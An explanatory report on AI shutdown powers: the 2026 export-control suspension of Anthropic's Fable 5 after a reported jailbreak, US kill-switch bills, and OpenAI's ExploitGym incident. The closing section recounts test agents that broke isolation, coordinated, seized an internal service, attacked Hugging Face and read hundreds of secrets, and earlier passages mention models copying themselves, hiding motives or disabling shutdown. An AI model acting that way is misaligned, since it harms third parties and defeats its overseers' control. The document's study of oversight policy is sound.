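Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block requests for help with potentially harmful tasks such as hacking.

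On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had got past some of Fable's safeguards, or jailbroken it. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Digital Today, citing Politico, describes an emergency meeting of senior officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and a request that Anthropic take the models down itself within 24 hours. An official told Axios that hours of talks early on Friday failed to persuade the company.

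The widely reported 90-minute deadline comes from a source at Anthropic, who told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and demanded that the company remove both models because of a "national security threat", without explaining the threat. That deadline would have passed at 2:30 p.m. The legally binding letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., by the company's account, and took effect immediately. The 90-minute deadline was therefore part of an informal demand made before the order, although some later accounts, such as Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), treat it as the time allowed for complying with the order. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m., a little over four and a half hours after the letter arrived.

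### What the letter required

The Commerce Department didn't publish the letter. At first outsiders had only Anthropic's summary of it and, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig noted, a US official's confirmation that it existed. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that Bloomberg published the text on 16 June.

Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement applied until further notice, and he threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The term "foreign person" covers people who are neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents, including those who work for Anthropic in the United States.

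The order's wording did not bar Anthropic from serving Americans. The company said it cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. No one outside the company has confirmed this, but it is plausible, since a company can hardly collect and check identity papers from millions of people in one evening.

News agencies disagreed about whether Lutnick gave a reason. Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Reuters reported, in the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, that he feared military intelligence services in China, Russia and other countries of concern would use the models. Both reports can be right, because Lutnick named the kind of risk the regulation requires but did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible or mention any facts about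 them.

### The dispute over the evidence

David Sacks, previously the White House's lead adviser on AI, gave the government's fullest public explanation. According to the summary in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), he said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a bypass serious enough to make a "cyber weapon" usable, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or pull the model. On his account, the government used export control reluctantly, as a last resort. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had paused access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. Nolan (2026) reports that officials also worried about unauthorised Chinese access. One official said they singled out Anthropic because no other model had reached Mythos's level.

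Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued that evening, described the bypass as asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the flaws the model found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. It added that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop all new releases.

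On 30 June Anthropic said that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the first statement had not mentioned. It said every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is older and much less capable. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, called the government's response "way out of line" with the report's contents.

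If Anthropic's comparison is right, it is a strong objection, because taking one model offline achieves little when attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But the comparison covers only the technique in the report, and officials could reasonably have feared that someone who got past the safeguards once might reach the model's more dangerous abilities. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi found the evidence worthless but still thought Anthropic should have taken Fable down when asked.

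In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic says CAISI's researchers have tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". That is in some tension with Kessler's answer, but the researchers' opinion comes from Anthropic's account, and they may have formed it after the order.

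### Export control as a stop power

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, usually in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department does not have to consult the public before sending one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that officials have used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. This was the first such letter to apply to every foreigner in the world.

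He cited two powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. The first, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, a regulation under the Act, allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in listed countries. The regulation fits the stated fear about China and Russia but is a weak basis for barring a Canadian programmer.

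Rozenshtein, a law professor who wrote before the order's text was public, thought it had a plausible legal framework, depending on what the government was controlling. He considered three possibilities.

- **The model's weights**, the numbers that make up the model. These are the clearest case of controlled technology, but they stay on Anthropic's servers. A control on them would affect foreign employees, perhaps including researchers needed to fix the problem, and not ordinary users.
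- **Dangerous outputs**, such as instructions for a cyberattack. These might count as information necessary to develop or use controlled items. To justify blocking all answers on this ground, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block the dangerous ones.
- **Any use of the running model**. This reaches the most people and has the least support in existing law.

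The published letter applies to the models themselves, including their "release" to foreigners. The essay in the Harvard Law Review argues that a user who types a question and reads the answer receives none of the model's weights or code, so nobody has released the technology to her. The government could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. But export rules already tolerate a similar risk, because giving a foreigner in the United States a program in machine-readable form does not count as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

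In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that were still on its website, the department treated remote use of software as outside export control, which also weakens its case. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access within the law, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked this power. The order therefore had a strong legal basis for foreign employees who handled the weights, but a doubtful one for customers, who made up nearly everyone affected.

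### Who else lost access

The order restricted access by nationality, although the bypass would have worked for anyone. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable while a British hospital lost it. Because the company couldn't comply more narrowly, it shut the models down worldwide, which dealt with the reported danger more completely than the order's terms would have.

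The order also took Mythos 5 offline, although its vetted partners were using it for defence and had no need to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's other models stayed available, which limited the damage. Still, Legion, an American company that makes software for trial lawyers, said it had instantly lost its main development tool. Legion employs Canadian programmers in Canada, but its American staff lost Fable too.

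### The staged restoration

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026). Tech Policy Press reported that the exemption also covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The restriction on Fable 5 stayed in place.

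Meanwhile Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which by its own figures blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. According to Anthropic, these include giving government testers early access to its most advanced models, telling officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, and providing computing power for joint research. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July.

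The new classifier addressed the original complaint. Anthropic also made promises about future models, which went beyond that complaint, while its main product was offline. Lutnick did not publish a list of required corrections, as the FAA did for the 737 MAX. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, had asked him in a letter what criteria would end the restriction and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

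### When officials may stop first and hold a hearing later

The Constitution's guarantee of due process normally requires the government to give people notice and a chance to respond before it takes their property. Courts allow exceptions in emergencies, and most of the reasoning for them comes from three Supreme Court cases.

In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), health inspectors decided that 47 barrels of poultry in a warehouse were rotten and demanded that the owner hand them over to be destroyed. The owner wanted a hearing first and argued that food in cold storage could safely wait. The Court ruled that the city could seize and destroy bad food at once, and that lawmakers could decide whether to require a hearing first. The owner could sue afterwards, and officials who had destroyed sound poultry would have to pay for it.

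*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) concerned a statute that required federal officials to halt a mine immediately if it put the public in imminent danger or threatened significant, imminent environmental harm. The Court upheld the statute because it addressed an emergency, its criteria were specific enough to control the officials, and review followed quickly. A mine operator could request temporary relief, had to receive an answer within five days, and could then go to court.

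*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) set the general test. A court weighs three things: the private interest at stake; the risk that the existing procedure will produce a mistake, and how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk; and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits before any hearing. The Court found this acceptable because he had been able to read the evidence and answer in writing, and could have a full hearing later.

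A fourth case, *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), is closer to the facts here. A presidential order had forced a Chinese-owned company to sell its wind farm projects near a Navy site. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the government should first have given the company a chance to see and rebut the unclassified evidence, even though the order concerned national security.

### Applying the tests to a model shutdown

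These cases probably allow officials to take a model offline before a hearing if they have good reason to expect a serious attack within hours or days. There was too little time for a formal hearing between Thursday evening and Friday night, but enough to show Anthropic the evidence and wait a few hours for its answer. The two sides disagree about whether officials did this. Officials describe hours of talks, while Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence and had to infer which report the order was based on.

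Under *Mathews*, the private interest was large. Anthropic was preparing a public share sale, and it said that hundreds of millions of people had access to the model. The government could answer that American courts have long recognised no vested right to trade with foreigners, but that argument applies better to foreign sales than to domestic ones. The risk of a mistake was also high, because the decision depended on a technical question on which the two sides disagreed. One inexpensive safeguard would have been to run Amazon's prompts on several other models and compare the results. The government's interest in preventing a major cyberattack could outweigh these considerations for a short time.

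What followed is harder to justify. Once the models were offline, nobody could use the bypass, so allowing an independent review would have reduced security very little. Yet Lutnick took 14 days to relax the order at all, and 18 to withdraw it. Kessler told Congress that other departments review licence applications but don't necessarily review "is informed" letters, and that they did not review this one. Export regulations let a company ask the head of the bureau, Kessler, to reconsider an action, but he would have been reviewing a letter from his own superior, with no fixed deadline. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual route for challenging a federal agency in court, so a challenger generally has to argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

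Legion tried this on 23 June in the federal court in Washington. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) quotes Legion's claim to a contractual right to use Fable 5. Customers face a further difficulty. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that nursing home residents had no right to a hearing when the government withdrew the home's certification, because the harm to them was indirect. Legion anticipated that objection in its complaint, which TechRadar quotes as saying that Anthropic "took no independent action" and had only obeyed the government. This is convincing for Legion's Canadian staff, but the government could reply that the letter never required Anthropic to cut off the American staff.

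No court decided the point. Legion dropped its case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a page by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. Anthropic did not sue over the directive and publicly thanked the administration for working to resolve the matter. A company that needs the government's permission to sell its product has good reason to negotiate rather than sue, so courts may not test a power like this for a long time.

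The Fable directive also affected companies that received no letter. On 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to show advanced models to the government before release. The scheme was voluntary, and Perez notes that the executive order expressly declined to authorise compulsory licensing. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the directive imposed the licensing regime the executive order had disclaimed. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI also limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process.

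Rozenshtein concludes that Congress should set standards and a procedure if Washington intends to switch such models on and off. Anthropic had similarly accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a "transparent, fair, clear" statutory process. The bills now before Congress could follow the mining law in *Hodel*. Officials could still act within hours, but they would have to meet written criteria and answer a request for relief within days.

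## American bills for an AI kill switch

In the months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, members of Congress and the governor of California proposed several versions of an AI "kill switch", a way to shut down an AI system quickly in an emergency. By the end of November 2026, none had placed a binding duty on AI companies. The proposals differ mainly in whether the company alone would control the switch or an official could also order its use.

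### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act*, in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would give the power to stop AI systems to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

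The bill covers AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It imposes duties on companies that operate such a system, or a product that incorporates one, offer it to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. It exempts purely personal, academic and non-commercial uses. The Secretary would have to update the definitions of covered systems and companies within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, so the dollar figures could change.

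Because the revenue test uses the previous year's revenue, a new company with a very successful model could initially have no duties under the bill. If the company released its first model in March 2027 and earned $2 billion by December, the bill would not apply to it until January 2028. The gap would be smaller for an established company, because once an older model brings it under the bill, its duties appear to extend to its other large models.

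Companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering requests, end users' access to it, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the model down. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The bill sets no limit on how long any of these may take and does not require companies to practise them.

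The Secretary may order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Any one of four events is enough:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
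- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

Three of these events require no harm, and the last is so broad that, read literally, it would cover a customer service program that began handing out refunds to improve its ratings. The Secretary's response must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, which should rule out a shutdown in such a case. The Secretary also cannot act on an incident that is only expected. The bypass behind the June export control order would probably not have qualified, because Amazon's researchers had demonstrated a weakness in the safeguards and the model was not pursuing a goal of its own.

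The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order, but doesn't need their agreement. The company must then preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it has carried out the order. Officials must verify this by audit, inspection or other means. Perez found no such duty in the EU's AI Act to confirm a stop.

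A company that breaks the rules could face a fine of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day if it defies an emergency order, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. For a company that only just meets the revenue test, the higher fine would consume a year's revenue from the model in less than a month:

**$500 million ÷ $20 million per day = 25 days**

The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, but the court has no deadline for its decision. The bill gives customers who lose access no right to use either procedure.

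The bill has no clause on restarting a model. Presumably the Secretary could lift an order or the court could set it aside, but the text doesn't say what the company would have to prove, and an order has no expiry date. A model could therefore stay offline after the danger had passed.

### Testing and the Hugging Face attack

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, but the bill might not have applied to that attack. All four events in the bill, including a loss of control, count only if they happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. Tom's Hardware's *Kill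 switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* concludes that a similar event in a test would not appear to trigger an order.

It is unclear whether the bill's exclusion for testing covers the attack on Hugging Face. The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", which the agents had left when they attacked. But it doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that its test was still running. Without the exclusion, a company would have to report every test that succeeded in provoking bad behaviour. Congress could remove the doubt and still spare companies those reports by excluding only behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

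H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus on 18 November, which should help him reintroduce the bill if it lapses.

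### Kennedy's bill and other federal proposals

The AI Emergency Button Act, proposed by Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build a kill switch, but would let the companies decide when to use it. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected.

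Paul argued that an open-ended requirement could cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into programs that analyse prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy refused, saying that another study could delay action further. Paul's objection only stopped the Senate from passing the bill quickly. The Senate could still take it up in the ordinary way before the session ends, although the New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy's Bill To Mandate AI 'Kill Switches'* reports that Paul had "officially killed" it.

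Most medical software companies would fall below the thresholds in H.R. 9917, which resolves part of Paul's objection. But a prescription program built on a covered model would stop working if the model did, even if the program had no switch of its own.

Representative Thomas Kean Jr, a New Jersey Republican, announced his own "AI kill switch legislation" in September, separate from Lieu and Moran's similarly named bill. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists Kean's bill and Senate bill 5417 among recent proposals to require a switch. Both bills were still proposals when CSET published the analysis on 12 November. S. 5417 may be Kennedy's bill, whose number the press reports leave out. According to the analysis, only some of the proposals would let officials order a shutdown.

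### California, from SB 1047 to Newsom's order

California's legislature passed a kill switch requirement in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill, SB 1047, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations at a cost of more than $100 million. It would have required developers to be able, before training began, to promptly carry out a "full shutdown" of the training and of every copy of the model under their control. Developers would also have had to state in writing when they would use that ability, and to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

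SB 1047 went further than H.R. 9917 in two ways. It would have applied during training, before a model had any customers or revenue. It would also have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines a customer was using to train or run such a model. No official could have ordered an emergency shutdown directly, but the state's attorney general could have sued for penalties and asked a court for an injunction.

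Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security, and that it did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. A small model that controls a water supply can do more harm than a large one that writes advertisements. The objection also applies to H.R. 9917, which defines covered systems by development cost, regardless of how customers use them. In 2025 Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but does not require a shutdown capability.

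On 18 September 2026 he issued an executive order to speed up independent oversight of AI and "advance the creation of an AI kill switch". A governor's order can direct state agencies to study a switch or draft standards for one, but outside a declared emergency it generally cannot impose new duties on private companies, which SB 1047 would have done. A binding requirement in California would therefore probably need a new statute.

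Congress might limit what California can do. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a separate bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's list of these areas does not include shutdown, so a state kill switch law might survive, though any reporting duties attached to it might not. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would preserve state laws that are more protective than federal law, but no bill text had followed a week later. Lieu has used the prospect of fifty different state laws to persuade the industry to accept a federal one.

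### Six places to halt an agent

Each of these proposals refers to a switch, but Perez's survey lists six places where someone could halt an AI agent. The table shows who normally controls each place and what a halt there can fail to stop.

| Place | Who usually controls it | Effect of a stop | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | The developer | Withdraws the model, or blocks one account or ability | The agent's program, which may switch to another company's model |
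| **Tool connections** | The agent's user, and the bank, e-mail host or other company behind each tool | Cancels the agent's keys and passwords | The model, the program, other tools and payments already scheduled |
| **Agent's server** | The user, or the cloud company that rents out the server | Ends the agent's program | Copies on other servers and instructions already sent |
| **Model's servers** | The developer or a cloud company | Stops those servers from answering anyone | The same model in other data centres |
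| **Chips** | The data centre's operator | Stops all work on those chips, including other customers' | The same model on other chips, and the agent's program elsewhere |
| **Power supply** | The data centre's operator and the electricity company | Shuts down the site once its backup power is off or exhausted | Every other site |

Stopping a model may not stop the agent that uses it, because developers often program agents to switch to a second model if the first doesn't respond. This avoids interruptions, but it could also keep a dangerous agent running after its original model goes offline. Cancelling the agent's access keys is often more effective, because that works whichever model the agent uses.

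Feldgoise and colleagues also describe stops at the network level, where an operator can block one internet address or cut the connections between many. They stress that an action at any level can be narrow or broad. For example, disconnecting one chip affects little, while disconnecting a data centre cuts off everyone who uses it.

The right choice depends on the incident. If a criminal is using a commercial model, the developer can block the account, the address or the harness, the program that connects the model to its tools. If an agent has escaped its test environment without its operator knowing, several companies may have to act together. Semafor adds that clever models can copy themselves across the internet, hide their motives or disable the switch, and that developers have already caught models attempting all three. These attempts don't show that any model has escaped, but if a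 copy did get out, shutting down the developer's own servers would not affect it.

The four actions listed in H.R. 9917 all concern the model and access to it. The Secretary could send an order to a large cloud company if it sold access to a covered model and earned enough from it. The bill would give the Secretary no power over a small business running an agent on its own computer, a bank that an agent reaches through a tool connection, or an electricity company. SB 1047 would have covered more of the businesses an AI system relies on, because it placed a duty on operators of computing clusters.

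Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a larger gap. Rep. Ted Lieu said in an article posted by his office that the bill as written would not affect them. A developer can stop its own service but not the copies on other people's machines. Some customers may move to open-weight models if they fear losing a hosted model to a government order.

### An order against an incident that lasts minutes

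Suppose a software company uses an agent, built on a covered model, to maintain its customers' databases. At 14:00 on a weekday, the agent starts deleting 20 databases a minute, for reasons nobody understands. Each loss costs $250,000, so the damage grows by $5 million a minute. The agent has keys to 2,000 databases and would delete them all in 100 minutes. These figures and the times below are invented.

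The software company notices after 4 minutes and calls CISA. Officials take 10 minutes to understand the report and 15 to reach the Secretary with a recommendation. Consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence takes another 10. The Secretary decides and sends the order to the model's developer in 6 minutes, and the developer carries it out in 5:

**4 + 10 + 15 + 10 + 6 + 5 = 50 min, and 50 × $5 million = $250 million**

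These times are optimistic. In June, access to Anthropic's models was lost about a day after Amazon's warning and more than four hours after the formal letter arrived. An order under H.R. 9917 would also need evidence of a covered incident, and in this example economic damage reaches $100 million only after 20 minutes. The Secretary could act earlier by finding a loss of control, but would first have to decide whether the agent was pursuing an unintended goal or carrying out a badly written instruction.

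The private companies could act faster, because fewer people would have to agree:

| Who stops the agent | How | Time | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody; the stop is automatic | The agent's program halts after 20 deletions | 1 min | $5 million |
| The software company | It cancels the agent's keys | 7 min | $35 million |
| The model's developer | It suspends the account after a call from the software company | 13 min | $65 million |
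| The Secretary | Orders the developer to act | 50 min | $250 million |

H.R. 9917 would guarantee only that the developer could suspend the account. In the example, suspending it promptly saves $185 million compared with waiting for the order. But the bill requires only the technical capability and doesn't require anyone authorised to use it to be on duty, so the 13 minutes would depend on how the developer organised its staff. The software company controls the two fastest stops, and it has no duties under the bill unless it meets the revenue test itself.

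The Secretary might also learn of an incident too late. A company has 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, whereas SB 1047 would have allowed 72 hours. The Secretary can act on information from anyone, but still has to know which company to order. That would have been unknown during the four days OpenAI took to recognise the Hugging Face attackers as its own agents. Feldgoise and colleagues write that officials would have to establish where the incident originates, the least disruptive way to stop it, who controls that mechanism, how to reach them, and how to check the result.

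Delegating some decisions might save half an hour in the example. The Homeland Security Act generally lets the Secretary pass functions to other officials, so the Secretary could authorise a CISA duty officer in advance to order the suspension of a single account under set conditions, while keeping the power to order wider shutdowns. A less senior official would then be deciding on thinner evidence, which is a smaller risk for one account than for a model with millions of users.

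A government order is more useful in an incident that lasts days. If agents keep spreading, or if a company believes its model is harmless and refuses to stop it, the Secretary has time to gather evidence and can compel the company to act. Kennedy's approach includes no such power, because the company decides when to use its switch.

### The dispute over a government switch

The bill's sponsors base their case on the spread of autonomous agents (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Lieu said that AI was moving from answering questions to taking actions, and that the government needed clear authority and a process for shutting down a rogue model. His article supporting the bill, *AI is already too powerful* (2026), opens with the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents carried out tens of thousands of actions.

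*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted a pause in development. The poll is evidence of demand for some kind of control, but not that a kill switch would work. Klaassen and Frazier warn that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use the switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. H.R. 9917 definitively answers only the first question, by naming the Secretary.

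**Political abuse.** Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that officials were very unlikely to use the power in time to stop an intrusion and "far more likely" to misuse it. The bill's wording gives this fear some support, because one of its examples of a loss of control is a system that disobeys its developer *or operator* in a "high-stakes context". If a military customer instructed a model to do something its developer had trained it to refuse, an official might try to treat the refusal as a covered incident. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes this scenario more plausible.

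Supporters can reply that the government already has a cruder tool in export controls. Unlike the June order, H.R. 9917 would require written grounds, proportionality and a report to Congress, and it would allow a challenge in the appeals court. These are improvements, but the report has no deadline, and the bill leaves export controls unchanged. An official who couldn't meet the new criteria might still send a letter like the one Anthropic received. To limit abuse, Congress would have to make the new procedure the only way to shut down a model used by Americans.

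TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the problem of continuity for businesses that depend on the model. A hospital's appointment system and a bank's fraud checks may run on the same model, and both would fail if an order shut it down because of an incident elsewhere. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, intervention could begin with less than a full shutdown. The company might first limit access, disable one ability or move customers to an earlier version.

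This would help if the fault were confined to one account or ability and customers had tested the backup, but an earlier version might share the fault. The bill also measures proportionality against the incident and doesn't expressly require the Secretary to weigh the harm the stop would cause. It lists disruption to critical infrastructure only among the matters to consider when writing the general rules. A simple fix would be to add such disruption to the conditions for an emergency order.

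**Attackers.** A mechanism for disabling a widely used model would attract hostile governments and extortionists. The risk would be greatest if officials held the switch themselves, but Anadolu reports that the Department of Homeland Security would get no direct access to developers' servers and that each company would carry out the orders it received. Companies that host models can already cut off their users, so the bill may add little that an intruder could exploit.

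Forged orders are a more likely weakness. The bill has no rule for authenticating orders, and employees who know that defying one can cost $20 million a day have a strong reason to obey first and check later. A code like the one that authenticates a President's nuclear launch order would be cheap, and companies could test it in advance.

Thierer also predicts that companies would meet only the government's minimum standard, which would create "a sort of false baseline of safety". Reason compares H.R. 9917 with the years of approvals and paperwork that it says held back American commercial drones. The comparison is weak because the bill doesn't require approval before a company releases a model, and its revenue test exempts small firms.

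The worry about minimum standards is better founded. A company could comply by keeping a shutdown procedure that nobody had ever tried, and officials would check it only after an emergency order. The sponsors can answer that a minimum doesn't prevent companies from doing more, and that the Secretary must revise the rules every year. Those rules could require unannounced drills in which the model must stop answering within a set time after the first alert. A company would then have to show that its switch works, and regulators would learn how long a shutdown takes.

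## Who can stop a model inside an AI company

An AI company can stop its own models without waiting for a government order if someone there knows a stop is needed and has the authority to make it. In July 2026, OpenAI took days to realize that a stop was needed, and it later promised to clarify who had the authority to make one.

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well AI agents could exploit software flaws. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, with reduced safeguards, and others ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation began exchanging messages, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests advanced AI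 models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

### From the first alert to the last shutdown

Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, the same day as the outside researchers' account.

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI's security monitoring flags unusual activity, and responders trace it to ExploitGym agents | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
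| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal service | OpenAI takes the service offline and pauses some tests |
| 7 July | Responders have fixed the flaws they know about | OpenAI approves a restart |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face detects an intrusion | Hugging Face locks the agents out |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
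| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring raises another alert | Responders begin stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI learns that its agents probably attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI blocks ExploitGym from running at all |
| 23–29 July | Staff find one more version of the research model still in use | OpenAI finishes shutting down that family of models |

OpenAI learned almost by accident that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Its responders found Hugging Face passwords and keys in the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face replied that it already had, because the attackers had used them.

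The agents first extracted confidential data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July. Measured from then, OpenAI's delay before it began stopping the tests was:

**8 days 7 h 25 min until the alert + 5 h 34 min until the stop = 8 days 12 h 59 min**

The attack on Hugging Face had ended six days earlier, so even an instant response to the alert would have come too late to stop it. The last five and a half hours mattered for OpenAI because at 14:43, while responders were still investigating, the agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from its cloud systems.

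Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion on its own systems, but luck may have helped. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped running at once, including all eleven that seemed most important in coordinating the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them, but don't know which one.

The decision on 27 June is harder to excuse than the slow detection in July. Responders already knew that the agents were using an internal service to exchange messages, and in late May another team had seen similar behaviour, as well as forbidden internet access. OpenAI says that the leaders in charge of incident response did not grasp the significance of those messages in early July, when the tests restarted. The people who could have ordered a longer halt lacked information that others in the company had. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios,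 2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

The timing may also have mattered. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on weekends, the last at 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. OpenAI does not blame staffing for the delays, but a stop power that relies on on-call staff works only as well as their instructions and their access to someone more senior allow.

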